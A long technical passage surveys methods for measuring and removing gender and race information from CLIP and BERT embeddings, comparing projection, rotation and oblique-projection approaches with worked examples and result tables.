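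The gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions is zero for a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, but it can be large for a perfect classifier. If 90% of women and 10% of men wear lipstick, a perfect lipstick detector has a gap of 0.8. The true-positive-rate gap is zero for a perfect classifier because it compares only people with the same true label, for example how often the classifier recognises female and male surgeons as surgeons.

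An overall gap can also shrink while some classes get worse. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports that switching off four components of CLIP's image encoder reduced gender bias overall. Switching off random components in the same layers did not produce the same reduction. But as bias decreased for "doctor", it increased for "nurse".

For search results, the usual measure is MaxSkew, the skew score that Chuang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) introduced it for job candidates on LinkedIn, and *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) applied it to CLIP. For the top k results,

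MaxSkew@k = max over groups of log(share in the top k / desired share)

The CLIP studies set each group's desired share to one divided by the number of groups. The highest possible score is then log 2 = 0.69 for two genders and log 7 = 1.95 for FairFace's seven race groups, so gender and race scores are not on the same scale. In practice, the lowest score is slightly above zero, because chance alone gives an average of about 0.025 when 1,000 results are drawn at random from equal numbers of women and men.

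The desired share also matters if the collection is unbalanced. When 75% of the pictures show men and the desired share is 50%, even a random ranking has a MaxSkew of log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) notes that zero skew means demographic parity only if the desired share equals the group's share of the whole collection.

A fair ranking doesn't show that the attribute is gone. Suppose one coordinate of every image embedding is +1 for women and −1 for men, and a search prompt has a zero in that coordinate. The coordinate then has no effect on the ranking, but a probe can use it to identify gender perfectly. Removing gender only from the prompts is meant to create this situation. Even a ranking with no measured skew can separate the groups, because a list of 500 men followed by 500 women has a MaxSkew@1000 of zero. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing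 for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) reports a lower gender skew on FACET than earlier methods, and suggests that faces, hairstyles and clothing still separate women from men after the projection.

### Combining accuracy and fairness in one number

Zhang and colleagues combine the two goals in a score called ABLE, short for Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation. It is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and exp(−MaxSkew):

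ABLE = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/exp(−MaxSkew))

For ViT-B/16, the calibrated projection changed the score as follows:

| | Accuracy | MaxSkew | exp(−MaxSkew) | ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing gender | 0.683 | 0.218 | 0.804 | 0.739 |
| After removing gender | 0.651 | 0.161 | 0.851 | 0.738 |

The scores are almost identical, though the edit lowered accuracy and made the search results more balanced. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the use, but the formula sets in advance how much a gain in balance offsets a loss in accuracy. For gender, exp(−MaxSkew) can't fall below 0.5, so at an accuracy of 0.683 a search that returns only men still gets an ABLE of 0.58, compared with 0.81 for a perfectly balanced search.

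The result also depends on which photographs are used to measure the skew. With UTKFace instead of FairFace, the same edit lowers ABLE from 0.774 to 0.732. It is better to report accuracy and skew separately, together with the probe results, which ABLE leaves out.

### What each measure can and cannot show

| Measure | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| New linear probe | A flat boundary still predicts the attribute | That nonlinear probes would fail |
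| New nonlinear probes | Curved patterns still reveal the attribute | That no better probe exists |
| Description length | How easily a probe finds the attribute | Removal, if the probe is overconfident |
| Frozen classifier | Whether existing systems still work | Whether the edit deleted information |
| Refitted classifier | Whether class information is still usable | Whether existing systems still work |
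| Probes for other attributes | Damage to labelled attributes | Damage to unlabelled ones |
| ImageNet and Flickr | Broad damage | Damage limited to a few classes |
| Random directions | Whether the choice of directions matters | Whether the loss was intended |
| Demographic parity gap | Unequal decisions | What the embedding encodes |
| MaxSkew | Unequal shares in the top results | Order within them, or what the embedding encodes |
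| ABLE | A fixed trade-off between accuracy and skew | Which of the two changed, or any leakage |

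## Whether words find the attribute in the images

If a new probe still predicts gender after a text-defined projection, the prompts may have given the wrong direction, as Chuang and colleagues suspect. Or gender may be spread over so many directions that removing even the best single one would leave most of it, as in Zhao and colleagues' description of bias in CLIP as a subspace. Better prompts or some labelled images would correct a wrong direction, while a spread-out attribute would require removing more directions and risk losing more of the other information in the embeddings.

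### What a badly aimed direction leaves behind

If δ is the difference between the two groups' mean image embeddings, projecting out a text-defined direction whose cosine with δ is ρ leaves √(1 − ρ²) of δ's length, or 87% at ρ = 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is still much larger than expected by chance, since two random directions in a 512-dimensional embedding space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

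The table shows how well a linear probe could use the remainder. It assumes that both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction, and that the probe starts at 94.7% accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues measured for gender before removal.

| Cosine between text direction and δ | Length of δ left | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.7% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 91.9% |
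| 0.7 | 71% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 75.9% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 69.3% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 59.0% |

Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.5 lowers the probe's score by less than three points. Real embeddings vary more along some axes than others, so a probe does better than this if the remainder lies along an axis where they vary little, and worse if they vary a lot along it.

Several text-defined directions can together cover most of δ even if each is poorly aligned with it. If the directions are perpendicular, their squared cosines with δ add up, so eight directions with a cosine of 0.3 each have a combined cosine of √0.72, or 0.85, and removing them leaves 53% of δ's length. Directions from real prompts overlap, so eight of them would cover less.

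### The gap between image and text embeddings

*Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions, even though training raises the similarity of each image to its caption. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 between two images or two captions, but around zero between images and captions.

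The cause of the modality gap is disputed. According to *Mind the Gap*, an encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, the image and text encoders start with different cones, and training preserves the separation. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap also develops when training starts without one, and that only a few embedding dimensions drive it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the explanations and concludes that the mechanism is still not understood.

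For projection, the size of the gap between image and text embeddings matters less than whether it is the same for every image-caption pair. If every image embedding equalled its caption's embedding plus a fixed vector g, subtracting one image embedding from another would cancel g. The difference between the embeddings of "female" and "male" captions would then equal the difference between the embeddings of the matching images.

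A single whole prompt lacks this advantage. An average similarity of 0.3 between captions means that about 30% of a typical caption's squared length is shared by all captions. Even if the other 70% lay exactly along δ and the shared part were perpendicular to it, the cosine between the whole prompt and δ would be only √0.7, or 0.84, and projecting out the prompt would leave 55% of δ's length. Projecting out two or more whole prompts also removes the differences between them, so this problem mostly affects single prompts.

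A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make text more useful. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, but zero-shot performance doesn't change in step with it.

### Whether text differences match image differences

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, measured how constant the gap between image and text embeddings is. For each class, they subtracted the average text embedding from the average image embedding and compared the result with the average gap. The cosine similarity was 0.94 on COCO and 0.83 on ImageNet. For single image-caption pairs on COCO, it was 0.70. They conclude that the gap is close to a constant vector, particularly for classes.

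Even so, the remaining variation could matter a great deal for projection. Let x₁ and x₂ be the average image embeddings of two classes, y₁ and y₂ their average text embeddings, and g₁ and g₂ their gaps. Then

(x₁ − x₂) − (y₁ − y₂) = g₁ − g₂

so any change in the gap from one class to another is exactly the error in using the text difference for the image difference. On ImageNet, the class gaps have an average length of 1.00. With a cosine of 0.83 to the average gap, each has a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.83²), or 0.56. If these parts are unrelated across classes, two gaps differ by 0.56 × √2, or 0.79.

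Suppose the image difference and the text difference both have a length of 0.8, which corresponds to two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.68. The cosine between the differences is then

1 − 0.79² / (2 × 0.8²) ≈ 0.51

The same calculation for COCO, with an average gap length of 0.88, gives 0.86. These estimates are rough, depend on the assumed length, and apply to object classes, not to attributes such as gender. They show that even when the gap is nearly constant, a text direction can match the image difference so poorly that projection would leave 86% of that difference. COCO's figure may be better because its captions describe whole scenes, whereas ImageNet supplies only class names.

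Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues also report that a classifier trained on image embeddings makes similar predictions when given text embeddings instead. This is good evidence that words and images share directions, but projection requires closer alignment than classification does. A text embedding can fall on the right side of the classifier's boundary even at a large angle to the image direction.

Work on image editing supports the use of differences. In *DeltaSpace*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a network, without text, to turn the difference between two image embeddings into an edit of a generated face. When they then gave it the difference between the text embeddings of "face with smile" and "face", it added a smile. When they instead trained a network on whole image embeddings and gave it whole text embeddings, it turned different faces into much the same average face.

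Lyu and colleagues describe the cosine similarity between image and text differences as high. Their plots use t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that neighbours stay together but doesn't preserve angles. They also adjust the edits afterwards to keep other facial features unchanged. A direction can be good enough for adding a smile but poor for deleting one, because an edit succeeds if the smile appears, while projection needs a direction that closely matches δ.

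Image and text directions could also correspond without being parallel. *CAST* (2026) argues theoretically that, after near-optimal contrastive training, a linear map takes each class's text embedding close to the average embedding of its images. The argument allows this map to change directions. If it stretched the second axis threefold, the text direction (1, 1) would correspond to the image direction (1, 3). The cosine between them is 0.89, so projecting out (1, 1) would leave 45% of the length of the image difference. The user would need to apply the map to the text direction before removing it, and fitting the map requires images.

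Some of the image information that reveals an attribute may have no counterpart in text. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that the difference in means explains most of the gap between image and text embeddings, but not their full mismatch. Part of the mismatch comes from information specific to either images or text. If details of hair or lighting help reveal gender but captions rarely mention them, a text-defined direction is unlikely to capture them, whatever words are used.

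In direct comparisons, *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) also found that directions defined by images reduced bias more than those defined by text.

### Removing directions learned from images

Zhao and colleagues learned their directions from labelled images, so their results don't depend on how well words match pictures. They first tested SFID, a method Jung and colleagues published in 2024. It trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict an attribute from the embedding's coordinates. It then replaces the coordinates most useful for this prediction with their averages over images that are hard for the forest to classify. With 100 of ViT-B/32's 512 coordinates replaced, a newly trained linear probe for gender still scored 94.0%, compared with 94.7% before.

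Zhao and colleagues' own method, SPD, deletes directions found by a series of linear classifiers. It then adds the same vector back to every embedding, which does not help a new linear probe tell them apart. The table gives linear probe accuracy on FairFace, in percent.

| Removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Gender, 100 coordinates (SFID) | 94.0 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
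| Gender, 1 direction | 92.9 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Gender, 5 directions | 67.7 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
| Gender, 10 directions | 59.3 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| Race, 1 direction | 94.7 | 71.5 | 60.3 |
| Race, 5 directions | 94.7 | 27.5 | 59.9 |
| Race, 10 directions | 68.3 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

The SFID result shows that gender is spread over many coordinates, but it could still lie along a single direction. The vector (1, 1, …, 1), for example, uses all 512 coordinates but is one direction. If δ pointed in that direction, replacing 100 coordinates would leave √(412/512), or about 90%, of its length, while projecting out the direction would remove all of it.

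Shared coordinates also don't reliably show whether attributes interfere with each other. Among the 100 coordinates most useful for each attribute, gender shares 37 with race and 31 with age. Zhao and colleagues call this severe entanglement, but two random sets of 100 would share about 20, and age and race share exactly 20. Two attributes can also share coordinates without sharing a direction, as the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Deleting ten gender directions left race and age almost unchanged.

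Race was harder to remove without affecting gender. Deleting the first five race directions left the gender probe at 94.7%, but deleting ten cut it to 68.3%. Deleting ten age directions made gender harder to predict (55.5%) than deleting ten gender directions did.

The number of directions removed may explain some of this. Zhao and colleagues say they removed one, five or ten directions, but the procedure they describe can remove one direction per class in every round, or up to seven for race and nine for age. If they were counting rounds, ten would mean up to 70 race directions or 90 age directions, and damage to gender would be less surprising. But race accuracy didn't change after "one direction" was removed, which fits a single direction better than a full round, so the table doesn't show which they counted.

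Zhao and colleagues ranked the coordinates for gender separately on FairFace and FACET to see whether the same coordinates encode an attribute in different collections. The top-50 lists shared 24 coordinates (4.9 expected by chance), and the top-100 lists shared 40 (19.5 expected by chance). They treat this as weak agreement that undermines SFID on new datasets. This is a reasonable criticism of SFID, but it doesn't show that the gender direction changed. When several coordinates carry similar information, small differences in training can change which ones a random forest ranks highest. Comparing rankings from two halves of FairFace would show how much of the mismatch is due to this instability.

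SFID also did almost as well as SPD in image search, even though it left gender easy to predict. In searches using gender-neutral captions from Flickr, SFID lowered the gender skew of ViT-B/32's top 100 results from 0.172 to 0.074, and SPD with five directions lowered it to 0.070. This difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

### How many directions an attribute needs

Because deleting one direction has little effect, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attribute is "distributed across multiple discriminative directions". *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the repeated classifier procedure they use, similarly justifies the repetition because several directions often capture part of the relation between embedding and attribute, so a new classifier can succeed after the first deletion. Both observations concern directions chosen by classifiers, but *LEACE* proves that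 removing δ alone is enough to linearly guard a two-valued attribute.

The direction that best classifies two groups can be the wrong one to delete. Suppose two equally common groups have means of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with independent normal noise whose standard deviation is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. The best linear classifier has weights (1, 4), relying more on the less noisy coordinate, and is right 98.7% of the time.

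| Direction | Accuracy as a classifier | Accuracy of a new probe after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), the best classifier | 98.7% | 77.2% |
| (1, 1), parallel to δ | 96.3% | 50.0% |

If a researcher deletes the classifier's direction, (1, 4), the group means still differ along the remaining perpendicular axis, (4, −1), so they would need a second deletion. Deleting (1, 1) instead is enough, because both groups have the same mean and spread along the remaining axis, (1, −1).

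*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes Mean Projection, which removes only δ, and reports that in practice this hides attributes from linear classifiers better than the repeated procedure does. The paper also notes that a few extreme embeddings can pull a group's mean away from most of its members, so a threshold may still separate most of the two groups after Mean Projection makes their means equal. This doesn't contradict *LEACE*, whose guarantee concerns convex loss rather than accuracy.

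Attributes with more values can need more directions. For seven race groups, a projection needs to remove at most six directions to make the group means equal, because the means weighted by group size average to the overall mean, so once six groups have that mean, the seventh does too. Fewer are needed if the group means lie on a line or plane. Five deletions, as in one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, may be too few for race even if the directions are chosen perfectly.

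For a two-valued attribute such as gender in FairFace, any linear leakage that lowers a probe's convex loss therefore remains because the deletion did not fully remove δ. Deleting ten classifier directions left the probe at 59.3% accuracy, about the same as the earlier table gives for deleting one direction with a cosine of 0.99 to δ.

Removing gender may still require several directions, because δ depends on who is in the pictures. The average difference between girls and boys may point in a different direction from the average difference between older women and older men. Equalising the overall means can therefore leave gender linearly detectable within an age group. Preventing this in all nine of FairFace's age groups could require removing up to nine directions, one for each group's mean difference. Similarly, a single edit meant to work on both FairFace and FACET may need to remove both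 datasets' mean differences.

Another approach removes the attribute before it reaches the final embedding. CLIP's vision transformers represent an image as a sum of contributions from many components, including attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) look for heads that push images such as waterbirds on land towards the wrong class, and replace the contribution of each of those heads with its average over the dataset. A few heads could carry much of the background information even if that information occupied many directions in the final embedding. They report large gains in worst-group accuracy, but their full method also strengthens heads that help identify the class, so removal may not account for all of the improvement.

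Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't show how closely the directions defined by prompts match the attribute in the image embeddings. A direct test would compute δ from half of FairFace and measure its cosine with the text-defined direction. New linear probes on the other half could then measure what remains of the attribute after deleting each direction.

Such a test may need relatively few labels. If two random embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.3, as in COCO, the squared error in δ from n images per group is about 1.4/n. If δ has a length of 0.3, an estimate from 100 women and 100 men would have a cosine of about 0.93 with the true δ, and projecting out the estimate would leave 37% of δ. With 1,000 of each, the cosine would be 0.99 and 12% would remain.

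## Whether the damage comes from the attribute or from the projection

When class and attribute directions overlap, deleting the attribute also deletes part of the class signal, however the edit is done. But a projection can also delete directions that have little to do with the attribute, or change the remaining coordinates so much that an existing classifier makes more errors. If either of these projection effects causes most of the loss, a different edit could remove the same attribute with less damage.

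A projection's deleted subspace contains every vector that it sends to zero, and its retained complement is the subspace in which the edited embeddings lie. In an orthogonal projection, the deleted subspace determines the retained complement, but an oblique projection can delete the same subspace and keep a different complement.

### What whole prompts have in common

Lian and colleagues argue that projecting out whole prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" removes the concept of a doctor along with gender. Suppose these prompts have the embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), where the first coordinate is the content they share and the second is gender. Together they span the first two coordinates, so projecting both out of the embedding (2, 1, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), which contains neither the doctor nor gender. Projecting out only their difference, (0, 2,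 0), leaves (2, 0, 1), which still contains the doctor but not gender.

In CLIP, the part that prompts share can make up most of a prompt's embedding. Chuang and colleagues measured the similarities between hair-colour and gender prompts on CelebA. If there is one prompt for each gender and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.9, those measurements imply that projecting out both gender prompts would remove 69% of the dark-hair prompt's squared length and 72% of the blond-hair prompt's. Projecting out only the difference between the gender prompts would remove 1% and 3%.

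Losing so much length does not necessarily harm classification. The direction halfway between the male and female prompts has a cosine of 0.826 with the dark-hair prompt and 0.831 with the blond-hair prompt, so it barely helps distinguish the hair colours. Rescaling the prompts to length one may do more harm. With both gender prompts projected out, the dark-hair prompt has a length of 0.553 and the blond-hair prompt 0.527, so rescaling increases the blond-hair scores by 5% more than the dark-hair scores, which can change the predicted class. When only the difference between the gender prompts is projected out, this imbalance is 1%.

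Image search has more to lose, because a search for doctors depends on exactly the content that "male doctor" and "female doctor" share.

### Removing only part of the attribute

Lian and colleagues' own method uses differences between prompts, averaged over several phrasings that a language model writes. These differences span the attribute subspace.

The method then removes only part of what lies in that subspace. Take an embedding of length one whose part in the attribute subspace has length s. The edit shortens this part to α and lengthens the perpendicular part so that the whole still has length one. With α = s, nothing changes, and with α = 0 the result is a full projection rescaled to length one. The cost is one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings:

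V(α) = 1 − αs − √(1 − α²) √(1 − s²)

Lian and colleagues choose the α for which α/s = V(α)/V(0). At this α, the share of the attribute part that remains equals the edit's damage as a share of the full projection's damage. When s is small, V(α) is close to (s − α)²/2, so the remaining share f = α/s satisfies f ≈ (1 − f)², which gives f ≈ 0.38. If the attribute part holds a fifth of the squared length, f is 0.39.

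The paper correctly calls this choice Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other edit reduces the attribute part further without making something else worse. But the same is true of every α from 0 to s, including full projection.

Partial removal deletes no information. The attribute part keeps its direction, and its new length depends only on its old length, so anyone who knows the attribute subspace can calculate the original embedding from the edited one. A linear probe trained on the edited embeddings should do about as well as before, because the edit shrinks the attribute part of every embedding by nearly the same factor.

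The edit does reduce the attribute's influence on similarity scores. Every image-text similarity includes the dot product of the image's attribute part and the text's attribute part. Keeping 39% of the attribute part on one side leaves 39% of that product, and keeping 39% on both sides leaves about 15%. With partial removal, editing both images and text therefore reduces the product more than editing only one. With full orthogonal projection, the first edit already reduces the product to zero, so the second doesn't change it. In a test on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, Lian and colleagues reduced the gender skew of search results from 0.203 to 0.134 by editing only the images, to 0.133 by editing only the text, and to 0.118 by editing both.

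They also prove that the similarity between an image and a text changes by at most √(2V) for the image plus √(2V) for the text. If the attribute part holds a fifth of the squared length of each embedding, this limit is 0.57, compared with 0.92 for full projection. A change of 0.57 could reverse almost any CLIP ranking, so the guarantee is weak in practice. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the limit concerns geometry and does not guarantee task performance.

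The measured results are more informative, and the table gives them for ViT-L/14, in percent except for the skew. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier recognises members of a class, reported for the class where that difference is largest. FACET's classes are occupations. Plain projection here means Chuang and colleagues' method, which edits only the text.

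| | Unedited | Plain projection | Partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, F1 for hair colour | 54.0 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| CelebA, gap by gender and age | 45.0 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| FACET, F1 for occupation | 70.8 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| FACET, gap by gender | 49.8 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| COCO, recall at 5 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| Flickr30K, recall at 5 | 91.0 | 84.4 | 90.4 |
| Flickr30K, gender skew | 0.203 | 0.141 | 0.118 |

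Partial removal does better than plain projection in every row, but the two methods differ in more than their prompts. Partial removal uses differences, leaves part of the attribute in place, and edits the images too. No experiment in the paper changes only the use of differences.

Adila and colleagues' method gives a hint, because it fully projects out differences between prompts. With ResNet-50 on FACET, F1 fell from 59.2% to 47.8% after plain projection, to 50.7% after their method, and to 58.6% after partial removal. Projecting out differences thus recovered about 3 of the 11 lost points, and most of partial removal's remaining advantage may come from removing less. The comparison is loose, since Adila and colleagues use different prompts and also strengthen directions that help identify the class.

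Image generation allows a fairer comparison of partial removal and plain projection, because both methods then edit only text. Lian and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 pictures for each of 34 occupations. For the five most lopsided prompts, either method reduced the more common gender's share from about 91% to about 70%. Lian and colleagues then named a gender in the prompt, as in "a photo of a male dentist". On the five hardest of these prompts, annotators found the requested gender in 75.4% of pictures from the unedited model, 74.6% after partial removal and 53.4% after plain projection.

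The wrong genders don't count as collateral damage. But an automatic score for how well all the pictures matched their prompts also fell, from 32.8 to 19.7 with plain projection and to 24.2 with partial removal. Partial removal barely changed how often the gender was right, so wrong genders probably don't explain most of the drop to 24.2, and even this milder edit seems to have damaged other content.

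### Whether projection amplifies other biases

Gerych and colleagues make a different criticism, that projecting out one attribute strengthens a model's biases about others. Let v be the embedding of a search query, Qv the part that the projection deletes, and d a unit vector for some other concept, such as a breed of dog. The cosine similarity between the query and d is

before: v·d / |v|

after: (v·d − Qv·d) / |v − Qv|

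If d is perpendicular to the deleted subspace, Qv·d is zero, and the similarity is multiplied by |v| / |v − Qv|. If the deletion removes a fifth of v's squared length, this factor is 1/√0.8, or 1.12. A query that was 0.05 more similar to "labrador" than to "pit bull" becomes 0.056 more similar. If d is not perpendicular, the term Qv·d can increase or reduce the bias.

The perpendicular case is realistic. In Gerych and colleagues' face and dog datasets, the average cosine between directions for different concepts was at most 0.03, though it was 0.23 in a dataset of fashion products.

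The derivation is correct, but the factor multiplies the query's similarity to every image by the same number, so it cannot change the order of search results or which images are in the top 1,000. The factor matters when a system uses a fixed cut-off. If a query's average similarity is 0.24 to one group's pictures and 0.26 to another's, a factor of 1.12 raises these averages to 0.27 and 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.28, neither group's typical picture passed before the edit, but the second group's does afterwards. The factor also matters when a system compares several prompts, as in the hair-colour example.

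Deleting an attribute can still change a ranking in another way. If a search ranks dog images partly by background and partly by breed, deleting the background attribute makes the ranking depend more on breed. But any edit that stops the search from using the background has this effect.

Gerych and colleagues propose replacing the projection with a rotation called WRING:

v − Qv + |Qv| w

Here w is a unit vector inside the deleted subspace that is equally similar to every attribute vector, so the added term favours none of the attribute's values. The term also restores the query to its original length, which makes the factor 1.

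When two attribute vectors have equal length, w points halfway between them, in the direction of their shared content. With the prompts (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), w is (1, 0, 0), and the rotation turns the embedding (2, 1, 1) into (2.24, 0, 1). Projecting out only the difference between the prompts gives almost the same result, (2, 0, 1). The rotation therefore addresses much the same problem that Lian and colleagues describe, although Gerych and colleagues explain it differently.

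### What the rotation changed in practice

Gerych and colleagues tested both edits on FairFace, CelebA and Spawrious, a dataset of dog pictures in which breed and background vary. They searched each dataset for words such as "attractive" or "ambitious" and measured the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. After removing one attribute, such as gender, they checked how this difference changed for another, such as race.

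Their main results use the absolute value of the change, so a fall in bias counts the same as a rise. An appendix shows whether bias rose or fell. In the table, the first figure is the remaining bias for the removed attribute, and the figure in brackets is the percentage change in bias for the other attribute. The third CLIP version was trained on LAION, an open collection of image-text pairs.

| Gerych and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14, LAION |
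|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.167 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| Projection, text-defined | 0.150 (−0.6) | 0.161 (−0.3) | 0.162 (+0.6) |
| Rotation, text-defined | 0.152 (−0.8) | 0.158 (+1.0) | 0.153 (+0.3) |
| Projection, image-defined | 0.048 (+26.7) | 0.047 (+20.8) | 0.040 (+5.3) |
| Rotation, image-defined | 0.048 (+0.4) | 0.045 (−1.5) | 0.044 (+1.6) |

When images defined the directions, projection increased the other bias on average, while rotation removed the intended bias about equally well without this side effect. The increases varied widely, with spreads of 16 to 21 points around the averages. The largest occurred when Gerych and colleagues removed race on CelebA and searched for words about behaviour. With ViT-L/14, projection changed the gender bias by 20.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for rotation. Because the bias started at 17.7 points and could not fall below zero, projection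 must have increased it in at least some searches. CelebA has no race labels, so this test used race groups predicted by CLIP's own zero-shot classification.

With text-defined directions, neither edit changed the other bias by more than about 1%. But the bias each edit targeted fell by only about a tenth with ViT-L/14 and rose with the other two versions. A text-defined edit may therefore look harmless here only because it has little effect.

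The way Gerych and colleagues built the directions suggests another reason for the contrast. For text, they subtracted neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" from the group prompts, which removes much of the content the groups share. For images, they used the average embedding of each group, which includes everything typical of a face photograph. Projecting out these averages deletes that shared content from the query, while the rotation puts weight back on it. Since the common factor cannot reorder images, this difference in how the two methods treat shared content must be what makes the rankings diverge. One could test this explanation by projecting out only the difference between the two image averages. If shared content is the problem, this should work about as well as the rotation.

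Rotation had only a small advantage in classification. Gerych and colleagues removed gender from CLIP and measured worst-group accuracy for hair colour on CelebA. They grouped the faces by gender and by three attributes they had not removed.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
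| Rotation | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

On each of the three non-target attributes, projection and rotation scored less than one point apart, and both scored below the unedited model. The accuracy gap between skin-tone groups grew from 5.3 points to 6.4 with projection and to 8.9 with rotation.

Results for clothing searches were mixed too. When Gerych and colleagues removed gender from ViT-B/32 using image-defined directions, projection raised accuracy for tops from 44% to 86% but lowered it for bottoms from 26% to 11%. Rotation changed accuracy less, to 52% for tops and 25% for bottoms. When they removed colour from the LAION version, accuracy for tops fell from 81% to 77% with projection and to 63% with rotation.

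These tests measure search results and classification, not leakage. Applying the rotation to stored images could make an attribute easier to recover. In the earlier example, a coordinate u is 0 for everyone in group A and either 2 or −2 in group B. If every image also has a shared coordinate of 1, projecting out both coordinates deletes the difference between the groups. The rotation instead moves the length of the deleted part onto the shared direction, and that length is 1 in group A and √5 (about 2.24) in group B. A linear probe could not use the original pattern, but it could separate the groups perfectly after the rotation.

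### Keeping the class signal where a classifier expects it

Holstege and colleagues change only the retained complement. Their method, SPLICE, is an oblique projection that removes an attribute while preserving the covariance between the embedding and the class. When both labels have two values, its matrix M must satisfy

Mδ = 0 and Mc = c

where δ is, as before, the difference in means between the attribute groups and c is the same difference between the classes. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the embeddings least on average. A solution exists unless c and δ point along the same line.

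Let the attribute direction δ be (1, 0) and the class direction c be (0.8, 0.6), so that the two overlap strongly. Orthogonal projection maps an embedding (a, b) to (0, b), while an oblique projection that keeps c maps it to (4b/3, b). Suppose a frozen classifier scores embeddings by their dot product with (0.8, 0.6) and outputs "yes" above 0.5. The embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 1 before projection, 0.36 after orthogonal projection, and 1 after the oblique projection, so only the orthogonal projection changes the output to "no".

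As in the *LEACE* example, the oblique projection rebuilds the first coordinate from the second, so it keeps no more information than the orthogonal projection does. A classifier refitted to the orthogonal version could do equally well by lowering its cut-off.

The same reasoning holds in any number of dimensions. Two embeddings become identical after a projection exactly when their difference lies in the deleted subspace. If two projections delete the same subspace, they merge the same embeddings, and an invertible linear map converts one set of projected embeddings into the other. Any linear classifier for the first set therefore has an equivalent for the second. Holstege and colleagues' theorem on refitted classifiers rests on this argument. Fitting with a penalty on large weights can still give different results, because equivalent classifiers may need weights of different sizes.

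They confirmed this on the short biographies used in earlier tests. The table shows the accuracy of predicting which of 28 professions applies after removing gender from BERT embeddings. For a two-valued attribute, all three methods delete the same direction, δ.

| Accuracy (%) | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| Orthogonal projection | 78.4 | 81.5 |
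| *LEACE* | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| SPLICE | 81.1 | 81.6 |

Refitting recovered the three points that orthogonal projection lost, so the loss came from the changed coordinates. *LEACE*, which doesn't use profession labels, avoided the loss just as well as SPLICE did.

SPLICE has a clearer advantage when class and attribute are strongly correlated. Holstege and colleagues selected biographies so that being a professor matched being male in 90% of cases. On this data, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance between embedding and profession, and orthogonal projection kept 0.1%. SPLICE keeps all of it by design. When they refit the classifier with a penalty, SPLICE was more accurate than both on a test set where gender and profession were unrelated. The advantage disappeared as they reduced the penalty.

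Preserving the covariance can also exaggerate the class. Holstege and colleagues removed smiling from raw CelebA pixels while preserving the covariance with glasses. The edit darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without them. They also edited the last layer of the language model Llama 2 7B to remove gender stereotypes about professions but keep factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". Before the edit, a one-unit rise in a word's factual-gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The multiplier fell to 5.9 after orthogonal projection and to 12.1 after LEACE, but rose to 24.3 after SPLICE. All three methods removed most of the stereotype's effect, but SPLICE made the model rely more on factual gender than before.

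Zero-shot CLIP is a frozen classifier, so the retained complement could matter there. Holstege and colleagues didn't test CLIP, and SPLICE needs embeddings labelled with both class and attribute. With two classes, a version built only from prompts would do no better than orthogonal projection. If it deletes the text-defined direction a, keeps the difference c between the two class prompts, and uses no other information, the classifier scores images along the one line in the plane of a and c that is perpendicular to a. Orthogonal projection uses the same line, so the decisions are the same before any rescaling. An oblique projection could only do better in this case by using information about how image embeddings vary, which prompts don't provide.

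### Leakage and retrieval on the same embeddings

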